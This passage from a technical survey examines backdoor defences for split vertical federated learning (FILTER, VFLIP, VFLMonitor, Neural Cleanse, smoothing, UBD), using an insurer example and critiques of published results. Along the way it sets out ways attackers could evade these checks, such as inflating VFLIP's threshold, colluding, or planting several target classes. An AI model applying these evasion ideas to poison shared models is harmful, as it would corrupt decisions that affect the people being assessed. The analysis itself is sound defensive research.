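| He and colleagues | Epoch 80 | 94.0% and 0.2% | 72.6% and 69.5% |
| Naseri and colleagues | Epoch 60 | 73.1% and 23.3% | 71.9% and 70.2% |
| Partial replacement | Epoch 14 | 88.7% and 17.4% | 72.4% and 71.4% |

These are large reductions for a loss of one to three points of accuracy. Hu and colleagues describe the remaining success rates as close to random guessing, which for ten classes would be 10%. That baseline is generous, because a clean model with 71% accuracy would assign only about 3% of images from other classes to the target class if its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes. So VILLAIN's 10.5% may include some remaining effect of the trigger.

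FILTER also worked with more parties. When Hu and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images among eight parties, VILLAIN's ASR fell from 91% to zero, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Zhao and colleagues did not include FILTER among the eight defences in BVBench, so it has not been compared with those defences under the same conditions.

Hu and colleagues removed parts of FILTER one at a time to find out which ones matter. The table gives the ASR that remained on CIFAR-10.

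| Attack | Full FILTER | Without the repetition filter | Without unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 10.5% | 14.1% | 55.1% |
| He and colleagues | 0.2% | 84.9% | 0.0% |
| Naseri and colleagues | 28.5% | 30.5% | 32.6% |
| Partial replacement | 17.4% | 12.7% | 28.7% |

The repetition filter is essential against the attack that replaces the whole embedding but makes little difference against the other attacks. Against VILLAIN, the loss filter provides most of the protection, and much of its effect comes from unlearning. FILTER might do better with a stronger form of unlearning. When Li, Koren and colleagues compared unlearning methods on an ordinary backdoored classifier, shuffling the labels of the suspect samples reduced the ASR from 100% to 30%, while increasing the loss on those samples reduced it to 3%.

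### Sensitivity to the thresholds

The insurer has to choose τ without knowing which attack it faces. On CIFAR-10, the replacement attack of He and colleagues had an ASR of 95% with τ set to zero, which turns the repetition filter off, and at most 0.2% at every other value tested, from 0.001 to 0.1. The choice among nonzero values mattered more for the other attacks. Raising τ from 0.001 to 0.1 reduced clean accuracy under VILLAIN from 71% to 67%. Hu and colleagues conclude that a large τ gives stronger protection but lowers accuracy. However, the ASR of the attack by Naseri and colleagues rose from 23% to 52% when τ was raised to 0.1.

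The right value of τ also depends on the scale of the embeddings, because τ is an absolute distance. If a supplier's bottom model produced values ten times as large, the distances would be ten times as large, and a threshold of 0.001 would catch fewer copies.

The defence also depends on the size of the new model's first training set. When the insurer started with 20% of each batch instead of 15%, the ASR of the attack by Naseri and colleagues rose from 23% to 35%. A larger share is more likely to include poisoned samples, which then train the model that is supposed to be clean.

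### When poisoned samples do not have a low loss

FILTER's weakest results on image data were against the attack by Naseri and colleagues. The remaining ASR was 27% on MNIST, 23% on CIFAR-10 and 32% on CINIC-10, though Hu and colleagues also report 28% for the same CIFAR-10 setting. On MNIST, the attack succeeded only 46% of the time without a defence, so FILTER removed less than half of its effect. The reduction on CINIC-10 is uncertain because the reported undefended ASR and clean accuracy match VILLAIN's to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

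This attack does not fit the loss filter's assumption that poisoned samples have low loss. Naseri and colleagues bring the embeddings of two classes closer together, so that the top model confuses them. If the model gives similar probabilities to low and medium risk for a customer, its loss on that customer is fairly high, whichever label is correct. At epoch 85, the insurer might therefore mistake some poisoned samples for clean ones and use them to start the new model. In the scoring step, losses of 0.7 and 0.9 would give a score of 3.5, higher than that of the typical clean customer in the example. Hu and colleagues similarly explain that some attacks have a success rate below the model's accuracy, so their poisoned samples may not have low loss.

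An attacker that knew about FILTER could try to keep its samples' loss high, for instance with a weaker trigger, though this would also weaken the backdoor. Hu and colleagues tested only changes in timing, with the attacker either starting at epoch 90, after the filter was already running, or stopping at epoch 97, just before unlearning began. Both changes lowered the ASR compared with the usual timing. The result for stopping early is somewhat surprising, since VILLAIN kept an ASR of 55% when the insurer skipped unlearning. Perhaps the new model forgets part of the backdoor when the last epochs contain no triggers.

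FILTER does nothing against the triggerless attack of Liu, Lou and colleagues, in which the attacker behaves honestly until training is over.

### The misleading results on the Bank data

FILTER's results look best on Bank, a table of customers whom a Portuguese bank phoned to offer term deposits, a type of savings product. The model predicts whether each customer will subscribe. With FILTER, all four attacks had an ASR of zero, and clean accuracy was 88.1% or 88.2%, compared with 88.1% to 89.8% without a defence.

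But most customers said no. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) puts the share at 88.7% in a version of the dataset with 41,188 customers, and Cortez and Moro (2015), in *bank-marketing*, put it at 88.3% in a version with 45,211. It is unclear which version Hu and colleagues used, because they report 41,188 customers and 16 features, but UCI's *Bank Marketing* (2012) lists 16 features for the larger version. With either version, a model that always predicted "no" would be about 88% accurate. The paper does not specify the attacker's target class, but if it was "yes", this useless model would also have an ASR of zero.

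The match is not exact, but the share of "no" answers in a random test set could easily differ slightly from that in the full dataset. A share of 88.1% would be quite ordinary for 9,000 test customers drawn from the larger version.

The other defences show the same pattern. Eight combinations of attack and defence had an ASR of zero on Bank, four of them with defences other than FILTER, and all eight had an accuracy of 88.1% or 88.2%. Every more accurate model had an ASR of at least 55%. If the defences had removed the backdoor and left a working model, at least some of the zero-ASR models should have had an accuracy near 90%. The most likely explanation is that these models rarely or never predict "yes".

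The summary score that Hu and colleagues use does not reveal this problem. It is

½ × (A/A₀ − R/R₀ + 1)

where A and R are the clean accuracy and ASR with the defence, and A₀ and R₀ are the values without it. A perfect defence scores 1. Against VILLAIN, a model that always answered "no" would score ½ × (88.1/89.8 − 0 + 1), or 0.99, the same as FILTER.

If the test added triggers only to customers who had said no, utility recovery would also fail to expose a model that always predicts "no", since that is the right answer for all of them. Measuring accuracy separately for each class would expose it, because the model would get every "yes" customer wrong. Repeating the attack with the other target class, as Zhao and colleagues do in BVBench, would too, because the model's ASR is zero when the target is "yes" and 100% when the target is "no".

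## Checking one party's embedding against the others'

The filters described so far compare an embedding with others from the same supplier, so they won't flag an ordinary low-risk embedding that the wearable provider sends for a high-risk applicant. But the insurer also has the healthcare centre's embedding and its own, and all three describe the same applicant. If the medical records point to a high risk and the activity data to a very low one, the insurer has reason to be suspicious.

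The insurer must first learn which embeddings usually occur together, because it cannot compare them directly. In horizontal federated learning, participants' updates refer to the same features, so a server can compare them and find any outlier. In vertical federated learning, the third number in the wearable provider's embedding has no counterpart in the healthcare centre's.

### How VFLIP learns what belongs together

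VFLIP, which Cho and colleagues describe as the first backdoor defence made for SplitVFL, learns this with a masked autoencoder, a network that learns to fill in hidden parts of its input. Unlike a confusional autoencoder, it does not disguise labels.

The insurer trains the network after the joint model is finished, using the embeddings that the parties sent in the last epoch. Training alternates between two tasks. In the first, the network receives every party's embedding except one and predicts the missing one. In the second, it receives only one party's embedding and predicts another party's.

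Some of these embeddings may already contain the trigger, but in a clean-label attack the trigger appears in training only alongside low-risk customers' medical records. When the provider later uses the trigger for a high-risk applicant, the embedding the network predicts from the applicant's medical records should be far from the one the provider sent.

### How one embedding votes against another

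Write hᵢ for party i's embedding and ĥ(j→i) for the network's prediction of it from party j's embedding alone. The prediction error is

s(j→i) = ‖ĥ(j→i) − hᵢ‖

The insurer compares it with a threshold for party i:

tᵢ = μᵢ + ρσᵢ

Here μᵢ and σᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the errors for party i on the training embeddings, and ρ controls how strict the test is. Cho and colleagues set ρ to 2 on four datasets and 2.5 on ImageNette. If the error exceeds the threshold, party j's embedding counts as one vote against party i's. The insurer does these calculations itself, and the suppliers do not know the result. With N parties, the insurer removes any embedding with more than N/2 votes against it.

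The earlier four-number example shows what this check adds to a length filter. The provider's honest embedding is (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 1.1), and the trigger changes the applicant's result once its strength reaches about 2. Suppose the network predicts (0.7, 0.0, 0.5, 0.9) from the medical records, and its errors for this provider have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3. With ρ = 2, the threshold is 1.2.

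| Trigger strength | Length of embedding | Length filter with threshold 2.5 | Prediction error | Vote against the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.49 | Accepts | 0.36 | No |
| 1 | 1.56 | Accepts | 1.01 | No |
| 2 | 2.15 | Accepts | 1.98 | Yes |
| 2.4 | 2.46 | Accepts | 2.38 | Yes |
| 3 | 2.97 | Rejects | 2.97 | Yes |

The length filter misses the triggers of strength 2 and 2.4, which are strong enough to work. The prediction error reveals both, because the insurer can now estimate what this applicant's embedding should be.

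### Rebuilding the embeddings

The insurer deletes the embeddings it has voted out and feeds the rest to the masked autoencoder. The autoencoder outputs a full set of embeddings, with substitutes for any missing ones, and the top model uses this set to make its prediction. The insurer therefore doesn't have to leave the provider's slot empty or turn the applicant away.

VFLIP rebuilds the embeddings for every applicant, even when no embedding has been voted out. This reduces accuracy somewhat for honest applicants, but it can weaken a trigger that is too small to detect. The network was trained to predict each embedding without receiving it as input, so the rebuilt version of the provider's embedding should depend mostly on the other parties. Cho and colleagues credit this step for VFLIP's good results against weak triggers.

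An undetected trigger may also distort the embedding rebuilt for the healthcare centre. The network has learned that the trigger occurs with low-risk medical records, so if the triggered embedding remains in its input, the network may make the rebuilt embedding look more like that of a low-risk person.

### What Cho and colleagues found

They tested VFLIP against VILLAIN and the version of BadVFL by Xuan and colleagues. In the main tests, one of four parties was malicious and either knew the training labels or had to infer them. They report that VFLIP cut the average ASR from 84.4% to 7.57%. Zhao and colleagues later got much worse results in their own tests. The averages by dataset are as follows.

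| Dataset | ASR without and with VFLIP | Clean accuracy without and with VFLIP |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% and 6.4% | 76.6% and 74.9% |
| CINIC-10 | 74.1% and 6.2% | 63.8% and 62.2% |
| ImageNette | 86.8% and 5.7% | 74.0% and 71.5% |
| NUS-WIDE | 90.5% and 8.9% | 83.1% and 80.8% |
| Bank | 66.3% and 9.5% | 93.8% and 91.0% |

Cho and colleagues give the accuracy losses as 2% to 3% of the undefended accuracy, which is about 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points.

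The Bank result does not seem to have the flaw that made FILTER's result on similar data misleading. When Cho and colleagues trained the masked autoencoder with only the first exercise, accuracy fell to 50% on what appears to be the Bank data (their table seems to swap the names Bank and NUS-WIDE). A model that always gave the same answer would score 50% if the test set had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" customers. In that case, VFLIP's 91% must come from a model that can tell the two groups apart.

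The second exercise mattered more in the same test. On ImageNette, the first exercise alone left the model with an accuracy of 25% to 41%, while the second alone did almost as well as both together.

The main tests used an unusually strong VILLAIN trigger, with a strength of 3 on most datasets and 4 on ImageNette. Bai and colleagues had chosen a default of 0.4 to keep the trigger hidden. A large trigger produces a large prediction error and is easy to vote out, so the averages in the table are for a conspicuous attack. Cho and colleagues also tried strengths from 0.1 to 4.5 and found that VFLIP did better than the other defences throughout that range.

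### Why two parties can never produce a majority

The rule is stricter than it sounds, because an embedding needs more than N/2 votes against it but only the other N − 1 embeddings can vote.

| Parties | Possible votes against one party | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | 7 | 5 |
| 16 | 15 | 9 |

The insurer can never remove an embedding when there are only two parties, and with three or four it can do so only if all the others agree. If each vote on a triggered embedding had an independent 80% chance of being correct, the insurer would remove it 51% of the time with four parties and 85% of the time with eight. Real votes are not independent, because each is based on comparing a prediction with the same suspect embedding. Even so, when the vote must be unanimous, one poor predictor can prevent the insurer from removing a triggered embedding.

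*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* describes the two-party case as one of the most common uses of the technology, but Cho and colleagues tested VFLIP with only four and eight parties. With two, VFLIP would still rebuild both embeddings, but it would probably base each largely on the other, so the attacker's embedding could affect the honest party's rebuilt one. Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected attacks well on the two-party Vehicle dataset. The published voting rule cannot give that result, so they presumably used another rule or measured detection differently.

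The strict rule does protect honest parties from having their embeddings wrongly removed. When the wearable provider sends a triggered embedding, the network uses it to predict low-risk medical records. The actual records show a high risk, and this mismatch counts as a vote against the healthcare centre's embedding. If one vote were enough, a two-party system would remove both embeddings. Under the majority rule, attackers who make up less than half of the parties cannot remove an honest embedding by themselves.

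An insurer with its own features could use a better rule when there are only two parties. It knows its own embedding is honest, so it could let that embedding's vote decide. This would make removal possible but cause more false alarms, since nothing would confirm the vote. Cho and colleagues mention that VFLIP can work with a server that has features, but focus on servers without them.

### What colluding parties do to the vote

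Colluding attackers add their triggers to the same customers during training, so the masked autoencoder learns that those triggers occur together. At prediction time, one attacker's triggered embedding will probably predict another's correctly and cast no vote against it. The insurer then has to rely on the honest parties. If a of the N parties collude, N − a honest votes are available, and removal is possible only if

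N − a > N/2

This condition matches Cho and colleagues' assumption that attackers are in the minority. With five attackers out of ten, the insurer could not vote out any of them. With six, the attackers could vote out every honest embedding, and the network would then rebuild the honest parties' data from the attackers' embeddings.

Cho and colleagues tested three colluding attackers among eight parties. VFLIP required five votes and only five parties were honest, so all five probably had to agree. It still reduced the ASR from nearly 100% to between 2% and 18%, with the highest values on Bank. Clean accuracy fell by 2 to 4 percentage points. Either all the honest parties detected the triggers, or rebuilding weakened those the vote missed. Cho and colleagues did not measure the two effects separately.

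### When the parties have little in common

The method depends on how well one party's data predict another's. A case with one number per party shows the effect. Suppose both numbers have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that their correlation is r. The best linear prediction of one from the other leaves an error with a standard deviation of

√(1 − r²)

If the trigger adds 1 to the attacker's number, the error also shifts by 1. At a correlation of 0.9, honest errors have a standard deviation of 0.44, so the shift equals 2.3 standard deviations. At 0.3, it equals about 1.05 standard deviations. At zero, the other party's number doesn't improve the prediction, so the best prediction is the supplier's average and the test becomes the distance filter from an earlier section.

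A weak predictor can also make a strong one less useful, because VFLIP pools all the errors for a party when it sets the threshold. Suppose that predictions from the medical records have a mean error of 0.6 and those from the application form have a mean error of 1.4, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The pooled mean is 1.0 and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5, so the threshold rises from 1.2 for the medical records alone to 2.0. The trigger of strength 2 in the earlier table has an error of 1.98, so the healthcare centre's embedding would no longer produce a vote against it. A separate threshold for each pair of parties would avoid this.

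Most of Cho and colleagues' tests used data that suit the method. Three of the five datasets consist of photographs cut into pieces, and neighbouring pieces of a photograph have a lot in common. The attacker also held features from the middle of each sample, which probably made its embedding easier to predict from its neighbours. Step counts and insurance application forms are probably less closely related. Joint training helps a little, since all the bottom models learn features useful for predicting the same label.

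This kind of check also conflicts with the purpose of the partnership. The insurer pays for activity data because they contain information that the medical records lack. If an applicant with a worrying medical history had become very fit, their medical and activity embeddings would be inconsistent even without an attack. If VFLIP removed the activity embedding and rebuilt it from the other data, the insurer would lose that information in a case where it mattered most.

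### Attackers who prepare for the check

Zhao and colleagues object that VFL defences rely on clean reference embeddings. Their objection also applies to VFLIP, although Cho and colleagues deliberately train it on data that include poisoned samples. VFLIP needs last-epoch embeddings in which the trigger rarely occurs with other classes and the attacker's other embeddings are genuine, but the attacker can interfere with both conditions.

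Cho and colleagues tested one way of doing so, in which the attacker also adds its trigger to some customers from other classes in the last epoch. The masked autoencoder then trains on the trigger alongside high-risk medical records, so the combination looks less suspicious later. But the top model trains on the same embeddings, labelled "high risk", and starts to unlearn the backdoor. As the attacker poisoned more of these customers, its ASR rose slightly against VFLIP but fell sharply against an undefended model, so the attacker would have to ruin most of its backdoor to get past the check.

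This result does not cover an attacker that tries to raise the threshold instead. In the last epoch, the provider could send strange embeddings without the trigger for a few random customers, which would not necessarily weaken the trigger's link to the target class. If honest errors have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the threshold is 1.4. If the provider then makes 5% of the errors equal to 4, the mean rises to 1.15 and the standard deviation to 0.68, so the threshold becomes about 2.5. The insurer could reduce this effect by using the median and a measure of spread that extreme values do not distort, and it would still have the rebuilding step.

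### Comparing the classes that each party suggests

VFLMonitor, which Xu and colleagues published in 2025, compares the parties' predictions instead of their embeddings. According to Zhao and colleagues, it uses the top k classes predicted from each party's embedding. Class predictions from different parties are directly comparable, so VFLMonitor doesn't have to predict every number in an embedding.

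The choice of k determines how much disagreement the insurer tolerates. A simple version of the test raises an alarm when two parties' lists have no class in common. With k = 1, it raises an alarm whenever their first choices differ. If each party alone is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that happens for at least 48% of honest applicants. With k = 2 and three risk classes, the test can never raise an alarm, because two lists of two classes always share at least one. The same is true whenever 2k is greater than the number of classes.

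More classes give the insurer more choice of k, but the test still weakens quickly as k grows. The chance that two unrelated lists of k classes from a ten-class task have no class in common is 90% for k = 1, 29% for k = 3 and 0.4% for k = 5. Zhao and colleagues found that k strongly affected the share of attacks that VFLMonitor detected and the number of false alarms. They object that k needs a different value for each dataset and that an insurer has no practical way to tune it.

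They also count VFLMonitor among the defences that need clean reference embeddings. VFLMonitor has trouble with weakly related parties too, though in a different way from VFLIP. It doesn't need the parties' data to have much in common, but each party must be able to predict the label reasonably well alone. If activity data are informative only in combination with age and medical history, an honest provider of activity data will often produce a wrong list of classes.

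Xu and colleagues designed VFLMonitor to defend against hijacking by a single party. If the provider and the healthcare centre both suggested "low risk", the insurer's differing prediction would look like the outlier. With only two parties, a disagreement would show that something was wrong but not which embedding to distrust, unless one of the two was the insurer's own.

### Examining the top model's response

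Yuan and colleagues' general backdoor detection (GBD) also works at prediction time, but it checks how the trained model responds to a sample. It uses two metrics, Class Activation Probability and Class Activation Contribution, to estimate how likely the sample is to contain a trigger. These metrics draw on the association between triggered samples and the target class, and on differences between the model's responses to clean and triggered samples.

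Such a detector could, for example, check whether the support for a prediction comes from several parties or only one. If the top model is a single linear layer, its score for "low risk" is the sum of a contribution from each party's embedding. For a real low-risk applicant, the insurer, the provider and the healthcare centre might each contribute 1 point, for a total of 3. For a high-risk applicant with a trigger, their contributions might be −1, 5 and −1. The total is again 3, but only the provider's embedding supports "low risk".

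This kind of detector does not need one party's data to predict another's, so weak correlations should matter less than they do for VFLIP. It also has no voting rule that fails with two parties. However, a strong contribution from one party does not prove there is a trigger, because some honest applicants will have activity data that are far more informative than the rest of their file. Attackers who split a trigger between them would also produce more even contributions.

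GBD also needs clean reference embeddings, as Zhao and colleagues note, because the insurer has to know what a normal response looks like. If the insurer took these embeddings from the training data, poisoned low-risk samples could distort the reference, as they can for a length filter.

### Embeddings that describe somebody else

Cross-party checks seem especially well suited to detecting the triggerless attack. The attacker behaves honestly during training, so a masked autoencoder can learn from clean embeddings how the parties' embeddings normally relate. If the provider sends a low-risk embedding for a high-risk applicant, the autoencoder should predict a different one from the medical records. Amplifying the false embedding gives the attacker more influence but also increases the prediction error.

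The check works less well if embeddings carry little information about the class. A typical embedding of the wrong class may then be no further from the prediction than many honest ones, and the insurer has to rely on the amplification to notice the attack. Liu, Lou and colleagues observe that the embeddings of a well-trained model form clusters by class, which should help both the insurer and the attacker. But even the defence they designed for prediction time had difficulty stopping the attack on complex datasets.

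## Reconstructing the trigger from the trained model

Filters look for a trigger in the embeddings that suppliers send. The insurer can also examine the trained top model, which it holds in full. If the model contains a backdoor to "low risk", some small change to the provider's embeddings will make it classify almost any applicant as low risk. The insurer can search for that change without having seen the trigger.

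### How Neural Cleanse works

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed this kind of search for ordinary classifiers, where the defender has the whole model and some clean inputs. Its example of a backdoor is a face-recognition model that identifies anyone as Bill Gates if a certain symbol is in the picture. To get the same result from a clean model, an attacker would have to change a large part of most pictures. In the infected model, adding the symbol is enough, so pictures need much smaller changes to be classified as Bill Gates than as anyone else.

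The defender tests one class at a time. It looks for a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and a pattern Δ, which holds replacement colours. Together they change a picture x into

x′ = (1 − m) ⊗ x + m ⊗ Δ

where ⊗ means multiplying position by position. A pixel stays as it was where the mask is 0 and takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1. For class c, the defender looks for the m and Δ that minimise

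average of ℓ(f(x′), c) + λ‖m‖₁

Here f is the model, and the loss ℓ is small when the model assigns the changed picture to class c. The average covers clean pictures from all classes. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The weight λ balances the loss against the size of the mask, and the defender adjusts it during the search so that the mask shrinks while the model still assigns nearly every changed picture to class c. The search uses gradients, as training does, but it updates the mask and pattern and keeps the model fixed.

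The defender now has a reconstructed trigger for each class. Write s_c for its size, ‖m‖₁. The anomaly index is

index = |s_c − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

where M is the median of all the sizes and MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of their distances from M. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator match the standard deviation when the sizes follow a bell curve. Medians are useful here because one abnormally small trigger hardly affects them. The test flags a class if its index is above 2 and its trigger is smaller than the median.

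In one infected traffic-sign model, the median trigger size was 64.5 and the denominator of the index was 13.2. One class had a trigger of size 16.1, so its index was about 3.7.

### Two invented ten-class models

In both models, the attacker has planted a backdoor to one class, and the search finds a trigger of size 12 for it.

| Model | Trigger sizes, smallest first | Median | MAD | Index of the infected class |
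|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 48, 52, 55, 57, 60, 62, 65, 68, 73 | 58.5 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| B | 12, 18, 25, 34, 45, 55, 66, 78, 90, 105 | 50 | 26.5 | 0.97 |

In model A, the nine clean classes are about equally hard to reach, and the infected class stands out clearly. In model B, some clean classes are naturally much easier to reach than others. The infected class still has the smallest trigger, but its index is less than half the cut-off.

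A stronger backdoor would not change the result for model B. Even a trigger of size zero would score only 50 / (1.4826 × 26.5), or 1.27. Since no size can be negative, a class can score above 2 and be flagged only if the median is more than 2.97 times the MAD.

The test also gives false alarms. If the sizes of the triggers reconstructed from a clean model follow a bell curve, each class has about a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard deviations below the median. The chance that at least one class falls that low is about 21% with ten classes and 90% with 100. With only ten classes, the estimate of the spread is also rough, which makes the index even less reliable.

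### Why the index cannot work with two classes

Many financial decisions have two outcomes, such as approving or refusing a loan, or treating an insurance claim as honest or fraudulent. Suppose the reconstructed triggers for the two classes have sizes a and b, with a smaller than b. The median of two numbers is their average:

M = (a + b) / 2

Both sizes are then the same distance from the median:

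M − a = b − M = (b − a) / 2

The MAD is the median of two equal distances, so it is also (b − a)/2. For either class,

index = ((b − a)/2) / (1.4826 × (b − a)/2) = 1/1.4826 ≈ 0.67

The test can never flag a two-class model, however obvious the backdoor, because the trigger sizes cancel out of the index. A model with triggers of sizes 1 and 1,000 scores 0.67 for both classes, as does a model with sizes 99 and 100. If the sizes are equal, the index is zero divided by zero.

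The test works only slightly better with the insurer's three risk classes. If the trigger sizes are a < b < c, the median is b and the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps. The smallest trigger exceeds the cut-off only if it is about three times as far from the median as the largest is. Sizes of 10, 40 and 60 give an index of 1.0, so the test misses a trigger a quarter the size of the next smallest. With sizes of 38, 40 and 40.5, the index is 2.7, and the test flags a class whose trigger is hardly smaller than the others. The insurer therefore needs another baseline, such as the trigger sizes in an earlier version of the model that it has reason to trust.

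### Searching embeddings instead of pictures

In SplitVFL, the insurer does not have the provider's activity data or its bottom model, so it cannot search for changes to the data. It has to start at the point where the embeddings enter the top model T. For the wearable provider and class c, it can look for the change δ that minimises

average of ℓ(T((h₁ + δ) ⊕ h₂ ⊕ h₃), c) + λ‖δ‖

where h₁, h₂ and h₃ are the embeddings of the provider, the healthcare centre and the insurer for the same customer. The average covers many customers, so the change must work whatever the other parties send. The insurer repeats the search for each class and each supplier. With two suppliers and three risk classes, that makes six searches.

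The penalty in this formula is on the change itself. The original penalty on the mask fails here because an embedding has no fixed limits. The colour of a pixel has a smallest and a largest possible value, so a small mask can produce only a small change. With embeddings, the insurer could choose a mask of ε at every position and a pattern of δ/ε. The changed embedding would be

(1 − ε)h₁ + ε(δ/ε) = (1 − ε)h₁ + δ

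which is almost exactly h₁ + δ. As ε shrinks, the mask's size approaches zero, although the change stays as large as before. If any change at all can force a class, its measured trigger size can be as close to zero as the search allows. The insurer can prevent this by restricting the pattern to the range of values in honest embeddings, or by penalising the size of the change, but then the result depends on the limit or measure it chooses.

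### What the tests found

He and colleagues report in *Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* that their attack resisted various anomaly detection methods.

Bai and colleagues ran a trigger search on the top model and report that VILLAIN always stayed below the detection threshold, but they give no index values. Two of their six datasets, on bank marketing and consumer credit, have only two classes. VILLAIN succeeded 98% of the time on the first and 100% on the second. If Bai and colleagues used the standard index, it would have been 0.67 on both, whether or not the search had found the trigger.

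Naseri and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse cannot stop their attack, but they report no experiment on it, as they do for noise and anomaly detection. They reason that the server receives embeddings instead of pictures containing the trigger. This explains why the server cannot search over pictures, but not why a search over embeddings would fail. They suggest that a server could test the model on validation data that include the trigger, but a defender would not normally have such data, and Neural Cleanse is meant to find a trigger without them. Their attack succeeded 79% of the time on Criteo, the advertising dataset, where the standard index could not have flagged it because there are only two classes.

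The clearest numerical evidence comes from Chen and colleagues, who applied a more recent search method, BTI-DBF, to the embedding layer. The method is designed to separate the features used for the model's main task from those used by a trigger. With two parties, it reduced VILLAIN's attack success rate from almost 100% to 18% on CIFAR-10 and 22% on NUS-WIDE. For gradient replacement, the rate fell from about 95% to 41% on both datasets. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 15 to 30 percentage points. A search over embeddings can therefore weaken a backdoor, but not reliably. Chen and colleagues' results for CINIC-10 and ImageNette are identical to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

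### Why a search may miss the trigger

One plausible reason is that some triggers spread over many positions. VILLAIN's success rate stayed high on all six datasets when its trigger covered at least 16 of the 64 values in the embedding. Suppose that the top model is a single linear layer and that "high risk" leads both other classes by 2.56 points. The planted trigger for "low risk" uses 64 positions, each with a weight of 0.1, so changing every value by 0.4 closes the gap. "Medium risk" has no backdoor, but one honest value has a weight of 1, and raising it by 2.56 has the same effect. The smallest change that closes the gap depends on how the insurer measures size:

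| Measure of size | Planted trigger for "low risk" | Natural change for "medium risk" |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all changes | 25.6 | 2.56 |
| Length of the change | 3.2 | 2.56 |
| Largest change to one value | 0.4 | 2.56 |

The planted trigger is the larger of the two by the first two measures and suspiciously small only by the last. An insurer that used the last measure, however, might miss a trigger concentrated in a few values. Bai and colleagues do not report whether narrower triggers were easier to detect, so their results do not show that VILLAIN evaded detection because its trigger was wide.

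Natural shortcuts are another possible reason. The bottom models learn to give customers of the same class similar embeddings, so a typical embedding of any class may be enough to make the top model predict that class. The triggerless attack by Liu, Lou and colleagues is good evidence that such shortcuts exist. They sent amplified typical embeddings to models trained without any poisoning. With two passive parties, one of them malicious, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and 94% on CINIC-10. If every class has such a shortcut, a reconstructed trigger for the infected class need not stand out. This could help the attack by He and colleagues in particular, because their vector starts from a typical embedding of the target class. This explanation is still an inference, since the triggerless experiments did not compare the sizes of natural and planted triggers.

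The attack by Naseri and colleagues may escape detection for a different reason. It links one source class to one target class, whereas Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on samples from every class. Such a change could be much larger than the real trigger. The insurer could search every pair of classes separately, but with ten classes this would take 90 searches per supplier instead of ten.

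Several target classes can also defeat the index. If the attacker in model A plants backdoors to more classes, each with a trigger of size 12, the index of the infected classes falls from 4.8 to 2.6 with four infected classes and to 0.67 with five. With three risk classes, two backdoors are enough. Trigger sizes of 12, 13 and 60, for example, give the two infected classes indices of 0.67 and zero respectively. The attacker Zhao and colleagues consider realistic gives each cluster of customers its own trigger, which could easily produce this situation. Multiple target classes cannot explain the published failures, though, because those attacks had one target class at a time.

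If the attacker never planted a trigger, the search has nothing to find except the natural shortcuts of an honest model.

### Trying to neutralise a trigger without finding it

Bai and colleagues also tested a defence they designed against VILLAIN's trigger. The insurer replaces each value in an embedding with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours. The original value has weight p, and each neighbour has weight (1 − p)/2. At p = 1 the embedding is unchanged, and at p = 0.2 the weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

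| Dataset | Attack success rate at p = 1 and p = 0.2 | Clean accuracy at p = 1 and p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% and 92% | 96% and 38% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% and 96% | 76% and 68% |
| ImageNette | 93% and 86% | 72% and 62% |
| CINIC-10 | 100% and 95% | 62% and 48% |
| Bank marketing | 98% and 96% | 92% and 80% |
| Consumer credit | 100% and 100% | 78% and 47% |

Smoothing reduced the model's accuracy much more than it weakened the attack. Even mild smoothing, with p = 0.8, reduced accuracy on the bank marketing data from 92% to 84%, while the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

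The trigger's shape may explain this. VILLAIN alternately raises two values and lowers the next two. If the trigger covers neighbouring positions, every changed value has one neighbour that moves the same way and one that moves the opposite way. The neighbours' effects cancel, so smoothing multiplies the trigger by p, leaving a fifth of it at p = 0.2.

But smoothing also shrinks the honest variation that could hide the trigger. In the earlier example with 64 independent values, the trigger shifts the top model's total by 25.6, or 3.2 standard deviations. Smoothing with p = 0.2 reduces the shift to 5.1 and the standard deviation from 8 to 1.6. The shift is still 3.2 standard deviations, so a top model trained on smoothed embeddings can recognise the trigger as easily as before. If the insurer starts smoothing only after training, smoothing weakens both the trigger and the honest evidence against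 it.

At p = 0, the two neighbours would cancel each other and remove this particular trigger completely. Bai and colleagues did not set p below 0.2, where accuracy would probably suffer even more. The attacker could also switch to a pattern that raises and lowers alternate values. At p = 0, this pattern would keep its full strength with its signs reversed, and the top model could learn the reversed version.

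### Estimating the trigger from the training embeddings

The Universal Backdoor Defense (UBD), by Chen and colleagues, avoids searching through all possible embeddings. The insurer has kept the embeddings that it received during training, and if there was an attack, some of them contain the trigger. It also needs a small set of clean validation samples, which in the experiments was 5% of the training data. UBD then proceeds as follows:

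1. For each class, the insurer selects the training samples that have that label and that the top model also assigns to it.
2. It divides their joined embeddings into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that places each point with the nearer of two centres. It treats the smaller group as suspect, because an attacker usually poisons only a few samples.
3. It subtracts the average embedding of the clean validation samples of the same class from the average of the suspect group. The difference is the estimated trigger.
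4. It adds the estimated trigger to validation samples from all other classes and measures how many of them the top model now assigns to the class it is testing.
5. It names the class with the highest success rate as the target class.

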